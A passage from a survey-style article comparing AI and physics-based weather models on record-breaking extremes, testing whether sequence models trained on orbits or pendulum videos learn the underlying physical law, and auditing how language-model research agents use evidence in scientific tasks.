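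The models were then tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The control models did about as well as those trained on all the data. The models trained without strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals. If a forecast began when the cyclone was already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day, they would have predicted a moderate Category 3 storm.

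The models trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so a weather service that relied on the usual scores would not have noticed the problem.

The models did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. Models trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific still forecast that cyclones there would intensify, and they forecast three of the 13 about as well as models trained on all the data. They had evidently learned from cyclones elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics did not help, although they were in all the training sets and many had pressures below 988 hPa. These storms get their energy in a different way, and their winds depend less on pressure. So a cyclone was new to a model because the training data had no similar storms from any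 region, not because of its pressure reading.

This is strong evidence about FourCastNet because the researchers controlled its training data. They expect other AI weather models to behave the same way, since those models learn similarly, but they did not test any.

### Dubai's rainfall

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined forecasts of the storm by two AI models, GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi. The storm brought twice the highest rainfall for that region in the models' training data. GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead. FuXi also predicted the storm but underestimated the rain.

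The researchers found evidence that GraphCast succeeded by applying what it learned from equally heavy storms in other parts of the world, which they call translocation. They found no evidence that it extrapolated from weaker storms in the same region. This agrees with the cyclone experiment, where strong storms in another ocean helped and weaker ones did not.

One storm is weak evidence, however, and case studies of extreme weather often conflict. Messori and colleagues cite two studies of the severe freeze that hit Texas in February 2021. In one, the AI model Aurora matched an American physics-based model a day ahead but performed much worse than it a week ahead. In the other, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model, beat HRES at several lead times.

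### Hundreds of thousands of local records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) counted temperature and wind records instead of using case studies. They divided the land surface outside Antarctica into about 244,000 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted anything beyond these values in 2020 as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these records come from the same events, since a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for days.

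Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and both models, along with Pangu-Weather, forecast wind better. For record-breaking conditions, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which conditions broke the previous record. Results for 2018 were similar.

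Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang calls this an "implicit ceiling" and contrasts it with the laws of physics, which also hold for record-breaking events.

Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme favours forecasters who exaggerate, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran checks that also penalized false alarms, and HRES still performed better than the three AI models. But two replies in October 2026 argued that the comparison was unfair because each AI model produces a single forecast that is meant to be an average.

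### Why a forecast of the average understates extremes

Developers usually train such models to minimize squared error. If Z is tomorrow's temperature, μ is its average over everything that could happen given what the forecaster knows, and a is the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(a − Z)²] = Var(Z) + (a − μ)².

No forecast can reduce the first term, and the second is zero only when a = μ. A model trained this way therefore learns to forecast the average.

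Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow there is an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 41°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 37°C. A model that forecasts 37°C on many such days will never predict a record, although about a fifth of those days will break one. On the record days its forecast will be four degrees too low, even if its probabilities are correct.

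*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error can grow with the margin even without a cap. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. On days that beat the 40°C record, a forecast that gets the average exactly right is too low by 3.1°C on average. On days that reach at least 42°C it is too low by 4.7°C, and on days that reach at least 44°C by 6.6°C. Zhang and colleagues took this almost linear growth as a sign of a cap, but here it comes entirely from selecting hotter outcomes.

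HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it shows one way the weather might develop instead of an average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this gives it an advantage on days selected because they broke records. Using a single run certainly helps to forecast the right number of records, since single runs in the first example would forecast 41°C a fifth of the time, which is how often it occurs.

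But it does not explain why HRES had smaller errors. On the days that reach 41°C, a single run drawn from the same possibilities would still show 36°C four times out of five. Like the forecast of 37°C, it would be four degrees too low on average, but its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) would be 4.5°C instead of 4°C. HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about those days or a tendency to run hot, or the dataset used to judge it may have favoured it. Wessel and colleagues' results support this. In 2022 HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of the Centre's other runs in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a typical run would do so about half the time.

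### Forecasting a range of outcomes

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If the record is 40°C and 10 of 50 forecasts exceed it, the forecast chance of a new record is 20%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble without mixing averages and single runs.

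Wessel and colleagues compared heat records set over land in 2022 with forecasts from a physics-based ensemble and two Google AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, when London passed its previous record, the temperature was above every member of the physics-based ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, but the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one that occurred.

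These percentages come only from days that broke records, so Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score over all days. In forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. WeatherNext 2 was well calibrated, since records happened 97% as often as it forecast.

Much of the physics-based ensemble's trouble came from its members being too similar to each other and too cool, a fault that forecasters know how to reduce. A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to between 9% and 16%, as low as for the AI models. But it overcorrected, and records then happened only 72% as often as forecast. The AI models still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble, but by a smaller margin than the figures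 of 39% to 45% suggest.

The test of WeatherNext 2 on record temperatures may have been easier than it sounds. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it beat everything from 1979 to 2017. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived forecasts for 2022 was trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 records may therefore have been no hotter than days in the training data for the same place and month.

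### Heat, cold and wind far beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by using records up to 2021. They tested how four AI ensembles compared with the physics-based one, again for 2022, as records were broken by larger margins. They measured the margin in standard deviations of the yearly extreme for that place and month. Their main measure was the weighted score for whole distributions described earlier, with all the weight on values beyond a threshold.

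| Forecast and threshold | AI score compared with the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead, at the record | 18% to 34% better |
| Heat, 2 days ahead, two standard deviations beyond it | 55% to 62% better |
| Cold, 2 days ahead, at the record | 34% to 41% better |
| Cold, 2 days ahead, two standard deviations beyond it | 20% to 42% better |

The AI models' advantage was smaller and less consistent for wind. Three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble at the record, but two of those three were about 5% worse than the ensemble ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

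The AI models' growing advantage on heat is weak evidence that they can foresee unprecedented heat, because it comes mostly from days without such heat. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble forecast heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as it happened, and the AI models gained by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases of such heat occurred, each a single place and time, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Three of the four AI models did worse than the physics-based ensemble on those cases. Avoiding false alarms is still a useful skill, since a city that keeps opening emergency shelters for heatwaves that never come will stop trusting the forecasts.

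The cold results are better evidence of that. In 203 cases, the cold was two standard deviations beyond the record, and all four AI models' two-day forecasts of these cases were better than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext 2's average loss on them was about half the ensemble's.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many of the most extreme ones. Both can be right, because past weather has to be estimated where there are no thermometers, and the two studies used different estimates. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analyses, the estimates of current conditions from which HRES starts, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for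 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appear in both.

To see how much this matters, Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. They took records set in 2020 according to ERA5 and compared the same two-day forecasts with each dataset. The table gives root mean square errors, in degrees Celsius for heat and metres per second for wind.

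| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analyses | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES is the worst of the four models when judged against ERA5 and the best when judged against the operational analyses, even though the forecasts and selected cases are the same. Each model tends to do well against the kind of data it starts from or was trained on. For wind, HRES is the best against both.

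Zhang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by judging the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analyses. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the operational analyses, judging both these and HRES against those analyses. HRES was again more accurate, even though GraphCast's developers had trained its version further on such data. So the choice of dataset weakens their conclusion about heat but does not overturn it for models that forecast only an average. Their conclusion about wind holds up well.

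Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles with readings from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check, although both datasets draw on them. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was better than the physics-based ensemble's by 10% three days ahead and by 19% half a day later, when most of the land surface was in daylight. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

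### The strength of storms

Strong winds remain a weakness of the newer models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. They could compare tracks for 41 storms from 2025, and for about 90% of these WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble did. But for roughly the first week, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the operational analyses. ERA5 also underestimates the strongest winds, so the models may have learned part of this error from their training data.

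Messori and colleagues found much the same in 73 published comparisons. AI models mostly do better on extreme temperatures and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of events and on records. The comparisons exclude preprints such as the October replies.

Which forecast is more useful can also depend on how much it costs to act on a warning. In one cited study, HRES caught more extreme events, while the European Centre's AI model raised fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more useful to people who could protect themselves cheaply, and the AI model was more useful to those for whom protection was expensive.

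### How new is a record?

The main results of both October replies come from 2022 alone, and a few large heatwaves can dominate a single year. Wessel and colleagues also tested an older version of GenCast on 2020. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble at forecasting records when judged against ERA5, but came last when judged against the operational analyses. Zhang and colleagues at least found the same pattern in two years with different Pacific conditions, which strongly affect where temperature records fall.

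More years of data would not settle whether the models can extrapolate, because a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in their global training data. When Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, the training data already included many such days in Spain. The records are also monthly, so a record for April may be an ordinary temperature for the same place in July. GraphCast could forecast Dubai's rain because its training data included similar storms elsewhere, and the AI ensembles may have forecast Britain's heat for the same reason. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but the results show that any such limits did not make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat in 2022.

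A model's accuracy also doesn't show that it follows the physics it would need to extrapolate. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances quickly grow into large ones, which is known as the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate AI models lack this effect. The version of Pangu-Weather that runs in one-day steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that runs in one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

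The frequency of rare events is also hard to estimate. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 simulated years from a simple physics-based climate model, and compared its heatwaves with those in 50,000 simulated summers. On its own, the AI model misjudged even how hot a once-in-a-decade heatwave would be. It was far more useful for guiding the physics-based model. The researchers ran the physics-based model 400 times in parallel, and at intervals used the AI model's forecasts to decide which runs to copy and which to stop. This gave accurate estimates for heatwaves expected only once in tens of thousands of years, with about a hundredth of the usual computation for the rarest ones. The AI model only had to rank the runs correctly, because the physics-based model produced the extreme heat.

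Nobody in this dispute has yet repeated the cyclone experiment with one of the newer ensembles. Researchers would have to remove the most extreme heatwaves in every region from the training data of a model like WeatherNext 2, then see what probability it assigned to those heatwaves. If it assigned them a probability near zero, its success in 2022 probably depended on having seen comparable heat before.

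## Experiments on whether accurate predictors find the underlying law

A weather model can forecast record heat accurately without anyone knowing whether it has learned the physics. Planetary orbits are a simpler test because we know the law they follow and can compare it with what a model has learned.

Accurate predictions do not always identify a law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, consider an object that circles a fixed centre at distance 1 and speed 1. At distance r, its acceleration towards the centre is 1/r² under an inverse-square law like gravity and r under a spring-like law. Both equal 1 when r is 1, so both laws produce the same circle with the same timing. Like green and grue, they agree on everything observed, however long and precise the recording. But if we release the object from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under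 the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring-like law. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by 0.138. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, one release identifies the right law about 75% of the time, and averaging ten releases does so about 98.5% of the time.

A record of many planets distinguishes these two laws, because the spring-like law gives every orbit the same period, while gravity gives distant planets longer ones. But a predictor can still do well without using a law of force. Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions from ellipses alone. For one planet and one sun, his ellipses agree with Newton's law. If another star passed close by, the planet would leave its ellipse, and only Newton's law would predict its new path.

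### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts as well as Kepler would also learn Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. They compared it with a baseline that repeats the planet's last position, which is already a fair forecast over a short interval. The transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's one step ahead and 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

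Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the transformer the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. After fine-tuning (further training) on these examples, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches many formulas for one that fits the data. Five samples of its answers gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the answers came from a simple method that had access to the true masses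 and positions.

The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass does not explain the transformer's failure. A small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer could not have worked it out from the positions alone, but for our own solar system the researchers had rescaled the forces so that mass did not matter. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect the orbits, and its answers still gave an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

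These formulas are good evidence that the transformer's answers did not follow Newton's law. But symbolic regression returns a formula even when the answers are erratic, so the formulas are weak evidence that the answers followed any other law.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on a solar system's state, which consists of its masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines a model's inductive bias through how it generalizes from a few examples. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalize according to the state.

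The probe is easiest to follow in a small case, where a player moves along a row of five squares and the model sees only the list of moves. From square 1, "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to square 2. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on 100 lists of moves with their labels, and record its predictions for other lists. They repeat this for 100 datasets. Let m_D(x) be the model's prediction for list x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and let φ(x) be the square that x leads to. The two scores are

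R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The first score is high if the model treats lists that lead to the same square alike, and the second is high if it treats lists that lead to different squares differently. A model that gives every list the same label scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The researchers then rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose predicted next move was always legal scored only 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second.

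Orbits almost never share exactly the same state, so the researchers measured how similar the model's predictions were for each pair of orbits:

I(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²].

This quantity is zero if the two predictions always match and negative otherwise. They compared it with the value for an oracle, a method that generalizes from the true state. A model with the right inductive bias would give values similar to the oracle's. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

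In the board game Othello, the probe suggested that models instead tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly but still got the legal moves right, which was all it had needed to predict the next move.

A model with a low score may still have learned something about the state. On Othello, a pretrained transformer scored no higher on the probe than an untrained one. But when trained to tell which player had more pieces, the transformer reached 96% accuracy with pretraining and 75% without it.

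In 2024, Vafa and co-authors studied a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan's streets, and concluded from its illegal turns that it had no coherent street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map. The model made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of its position, especially on trips much longer than those it was trained on. Researchers could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it lacked a map or was failing to use one.

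### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the orbit model and found that it had learned only roughly which positions are close together. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The model starts with a random set of numbers for every bin, so it has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other. After training, the best linear estimate of a planet's coordinate from these numbers had an R² of 0.86, where R² is the share of the variation explained and 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

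Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map cannot reliably calculate distances, let alone forces. This may not be the whole explanation, because the same model predicted positions very accurately and so must have represented them somehow. Liu and colleagues accept that the model could have stored the map in a more complicated form.

Using simpler simulated orbits, they made three changes. First, they gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. With this change, small errors grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. Second, they added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct such errors. With both changes, the model predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, but it still did not represent forces precisely.

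The third change limited how many past positions the model could use. Liu and colleagues then checked how well they could read two kinds of quantity from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They conclude that the model with 100 positions works like Kepler, by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it, and that the model with two positions works like Newton. This is plausible, but reading a quantity from a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it.

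### Who supplied the decisive assumption?

The reason two positions lead to a force can be seen from a standard approximation. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, a(t) is its acceleration and h is a short interval, then

r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + h²a(t).

The first two terms give the planet's next position if its velocity stays constant, and a network can easily calculate them from the two positions. A more accurate prediction requires the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With only two positions, the network has no ellipse to fit, so it almost has to learn something equivalent to the force.

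The simpler data also helped. Every sun had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest, so two positions would not have been enough to determine how strongly a sun pulls.

The researchers supplied the decisive assumption in this experiment by limiting the model to two positions, a number they chose because they knew the form of Newton's equations. This assumption is much weaker than Newton's law, since it would hold equally well for a spring-like force, and the model still had to learn from the data how the force varies with distance. But models that saw more positions made better predictions, so selecting the model with the smallest error would have meant keeping one based on Kepler's ellipses.

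They also found the force because they looked for it, and they acknowledge that this method requires knowing what to look for. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that frequencies inside a predictive model varied with orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −3/2 in Kepler's third law. But the researchers knew which two quantities to compare, and the result is a regularity of orbits, not a law of force.

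Video models provide better evidence that prediction alone can teach a law. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six of them on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded the models only for matching the videos. A real pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. Its period is about T₀(1 + θ²/16), where T₀ is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians. The period is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. The terms behind this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. Yet after seeing two seconds of a swing, five of the six models reproduced the effect.

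When the models started from a single image of a lamp released at 60°, only Wan reproduced the effect, and only in three of four attempts. Hunyuan had the second-smallest error in predicting motion, but the lamp in its video did not move. A small average error therefore did not show in which situations a model would follow the law.

### Right results with wrong explanations

AI agents built on language models explain their results in words, so researchers can compare the explanation with the data. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave such agents a simulated particle detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so its first photons arrive in a sharp burst. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light is more spread out in time. One measure known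 to work is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At 10 metres, this share is about 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

The 20 main runs used Claude Opus 4.6, with five runs for each of four sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| Open question | None chose the known measure, and three defended a wrong mechanism |
| Five required steps, including a search for possible errors | None defended a wrong mechanism, but three fell back on counting photons |
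| Known measure and its explanation supplied | All five used it correctly |
| False hint that electrons produce more early light | All five rejected the hint, but one defended a wrong mechanism for another measure |

In total, four of the 20 agents got a result that looked right and defended it with a wrong mechanism. So did three of eight agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of the Gemini agents that followed the required steps made this mistake, so the steps did not help them.

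The three agents with the open question measured the share of photons in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst, but their own data showed the opposite for the first nanosecond. Electrons scored higher because they produced about eight times as many photons. With more photons, a few are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the event and leaves most of the others in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, the share was 51% for both. The agents had noticed the difference shrinking and limited their claims to short distances, but their explanation was wrong at short distances too.

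### Repeating a claim under adjacent conditions

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check to catch explanations that fail when conditions change. A reviewer writes down the agent's explanation and predicts from it which way the result should go under a nearby condition that the agent did not use as evidence. The reviewer then finds or generates data for that condition and flags the claim if the prediction fails.

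One Gemini agent argued that electron showers spread out the light, so arrival times should vary more for electrons than for muons at every distance. Its own results already contradicted this. The standard deviations were 5.7 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.7 for muons at 10 metres, as it predicted, but 9.1 and 10.3 at 20 metres, and 6.6 and 8.8 at 25 metres.

The check caught four of the seven wrong explanations. To catch the other three, which were about the sharper burst, Eulig had to calculate the known measure on the agents' data, which is possible only when someone already knows a good measure. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is only weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new runs.

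The check can also flag a correct explanation by chance. Each simulation contained only 50 particles of one kind, and at 25 metres even the known measure pointed the wrong way in 11 of 26 runs. One of the four claims the check flagged failed at 25 metres because of a chance reversal that disappeared when Eulig combined the runs. Simulating more particles would reduce this problem. Passing the check does not prove an explanation right either, because a wrong one may make the same prediction under the new condition, as the two laws do for a circular orbit.

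The study is small, with one task and one person classifying the explanations. Even if the 20 main runs were a random sample, four failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from 6% to 44%. Eulig claims only that this kind of failure exists, not that it is common.

### Worlds with invented laws

An agent might also recite a law it remembers from its training text. To prevent this, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws. Agents chose where to place particles, watched them move, and then submitted an explanation and a program to predict further motion. An agent passed a world only if both were good. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions but passed only 22% on a single attempt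 and 36% at least once in five.

In one world, the force weakens with distance more slowly than under an inverse-square law. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law, which still predicted the test particles' positions very accurately. In another world, the force alternates between attraction and repulsion. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the particles' velocities oscillating, measured them for longer and found the law. In another run, it guessed from the first moments that the force was a steady attraction, then tested this over even shorter times. The tests all fit the guess because none lasted long enough for the force to change, so it submitted the wrong law.

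Newer models also show a gap between fitting data and finding the law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 118 problems from published research. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, with ties counted as half. In a second test with altered laws, GPT-6 scored 72% for recovering their structure, well ahead of the other models. Finding the published formula but missing the alteration earned a score of 50%.

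*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, without telling them that the physics might be altered. GPT-6-Astra found the altered law and had adequate evidence for it in 7 of 42 runs, and the other 11 models never did. When GPT-6-Astra was told to look for a law and given a clue, it succeeded in 12 of 42 runs, though a difference that size could be due to chance.

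The researchers also included a room with ordinary physics. Another language model, acting as judge, rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this room for claiming altered laws or explaining ordinary events without enough evidence. In one rejected report, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result.

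## How AI research agents treat evidence

DeepSeek-Flash could have tested its claim about friction by starting the ball at the same speed on both tiles. More than 20 years ago, a laboratory robot called Adam chose experiments that would separate rival explanations in this way. Ross King, who helped create Adam, describes how it worked in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, his survey of automated science.

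Adam studied what genes do in yeast. It stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses as statements in formal logic, and gave each hypothesis a probability. It then picked an experiment for which the hypotheses predicted different results, grew the yeast with its own robotic equipment, interpreted the results and revised the probabilities. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming its own hypotheses and testing them in physical experiments.

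The best next experiment depends on what it costs and how much work it leaves. Let H be the hypotheses still in play, c(e) the cost of experiment e, and H(e, o) the hypotheses that remain after outcome o. The lowest expected cost of finding the right hypothesis is then

V(H) = minₑ [c(e) + Σₒ P(o | e, H) V(H(e, o))].

Suppose there are 16 equally likely hypotheses and every experiment costs the same. Testing them one at a time takes 8.4 experiments on average. But if half of the hypotheses predict that the yeast will grow and half predict that it won't, one experiment rules out eight of them, and four experiments are enough if each halves the hypotheses that remain. If all 16 predict the same outcome, the experiment rules out none of them. Calculating the best sequence is usually too slow, so real systems use shortcuts. Even so, King reports that Adam's method was competitive with human choices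 in 2004 and much more efficient than choosing at random or always running the cheapest experiment.

Comparing hypotheses with Bayes' theorem works only if the right one is on the list. Suppose there are two hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 50%, and a result has a probability of 0.1% under the first and 0.01% under the second. Bayes' theorem raises the first to 91%, even though the result was very unlikely under both. King therefore wants automated scientists to check separately whether any of their hypotheses predicts the data well. An unexpected result can also come from a faulty instrument or a contaminated sample, so the most informative next step may be a control experiment with a known answer.

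### Auditing what agents do with their results

Researchers can read Adam's hypotheses and probabilities directly, but agents built on language models reason in prose, so researchers first have to work out which hypotheses an agent was using and what led it to change them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran such agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown metal ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and analysed the reasoning in 626 complete records of runs, called traces.

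A language model coded the traces in two passes. It first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, then linked them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers defined good and bad habits as patterns in these links. For example, evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored. By these definitions, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%.

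| Share of traces containing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A revision because of contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction the agent left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected it was an isopropyl ester. A simulation of that ester gave a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had three. The agent concluded that the molecule was not an isopropyl ester. It then submitted isopropyl ester as its final answer and dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error.

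Each percentage is the share of traces in which a habit appeared at least once, which makes it easy to misread. An agent that gathers 20 results and has a 5% chance of ignoring each one will ignore at least one in 64% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have the highest figure for ignored evidence partly because it used its tools the most. In many runs, nothing may have contradicted the first hypothesis, so the 26% figure does not mean that agents kept refuted hypotheses in the remaining traces. It is fairer to compare revisions with unresolved contradictions. Averaged over the three models, 25% of traces contained a revision and 18% contained an unresolved contradiction, though one trace can contain both.

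The coder was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test. Three experts reviewed its work on 25 traces and agreed with about 96% of its labels. But people checking existing labels can easily overlook a missing link, and a missing link makes evidence look ignored. The coder read each trace in short overlapping sections and was instructed to omit any link it was unsure of, so it could have missed evidence that an agent used much later. The true figure for ignored evidence may therefore be below 68%.

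Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that better scaffolding, the software that prompts a model and connects it to tools, cannot fix these habits. In their analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They also gave agents the first part of a successful run, but in the domains that required the most reasoning, this helped only when the agents received nearly the whole run. However, they compared only two simple scaffolds, so their results are weak evidence about more elaborate ones.

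### Whether newer models do better

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced both. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a scaffold that makes GPT-5.5 handle hypotheses somewhat as Adam did. The agent records a probability for each hypothesis and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or above and refuted at 20% or below.

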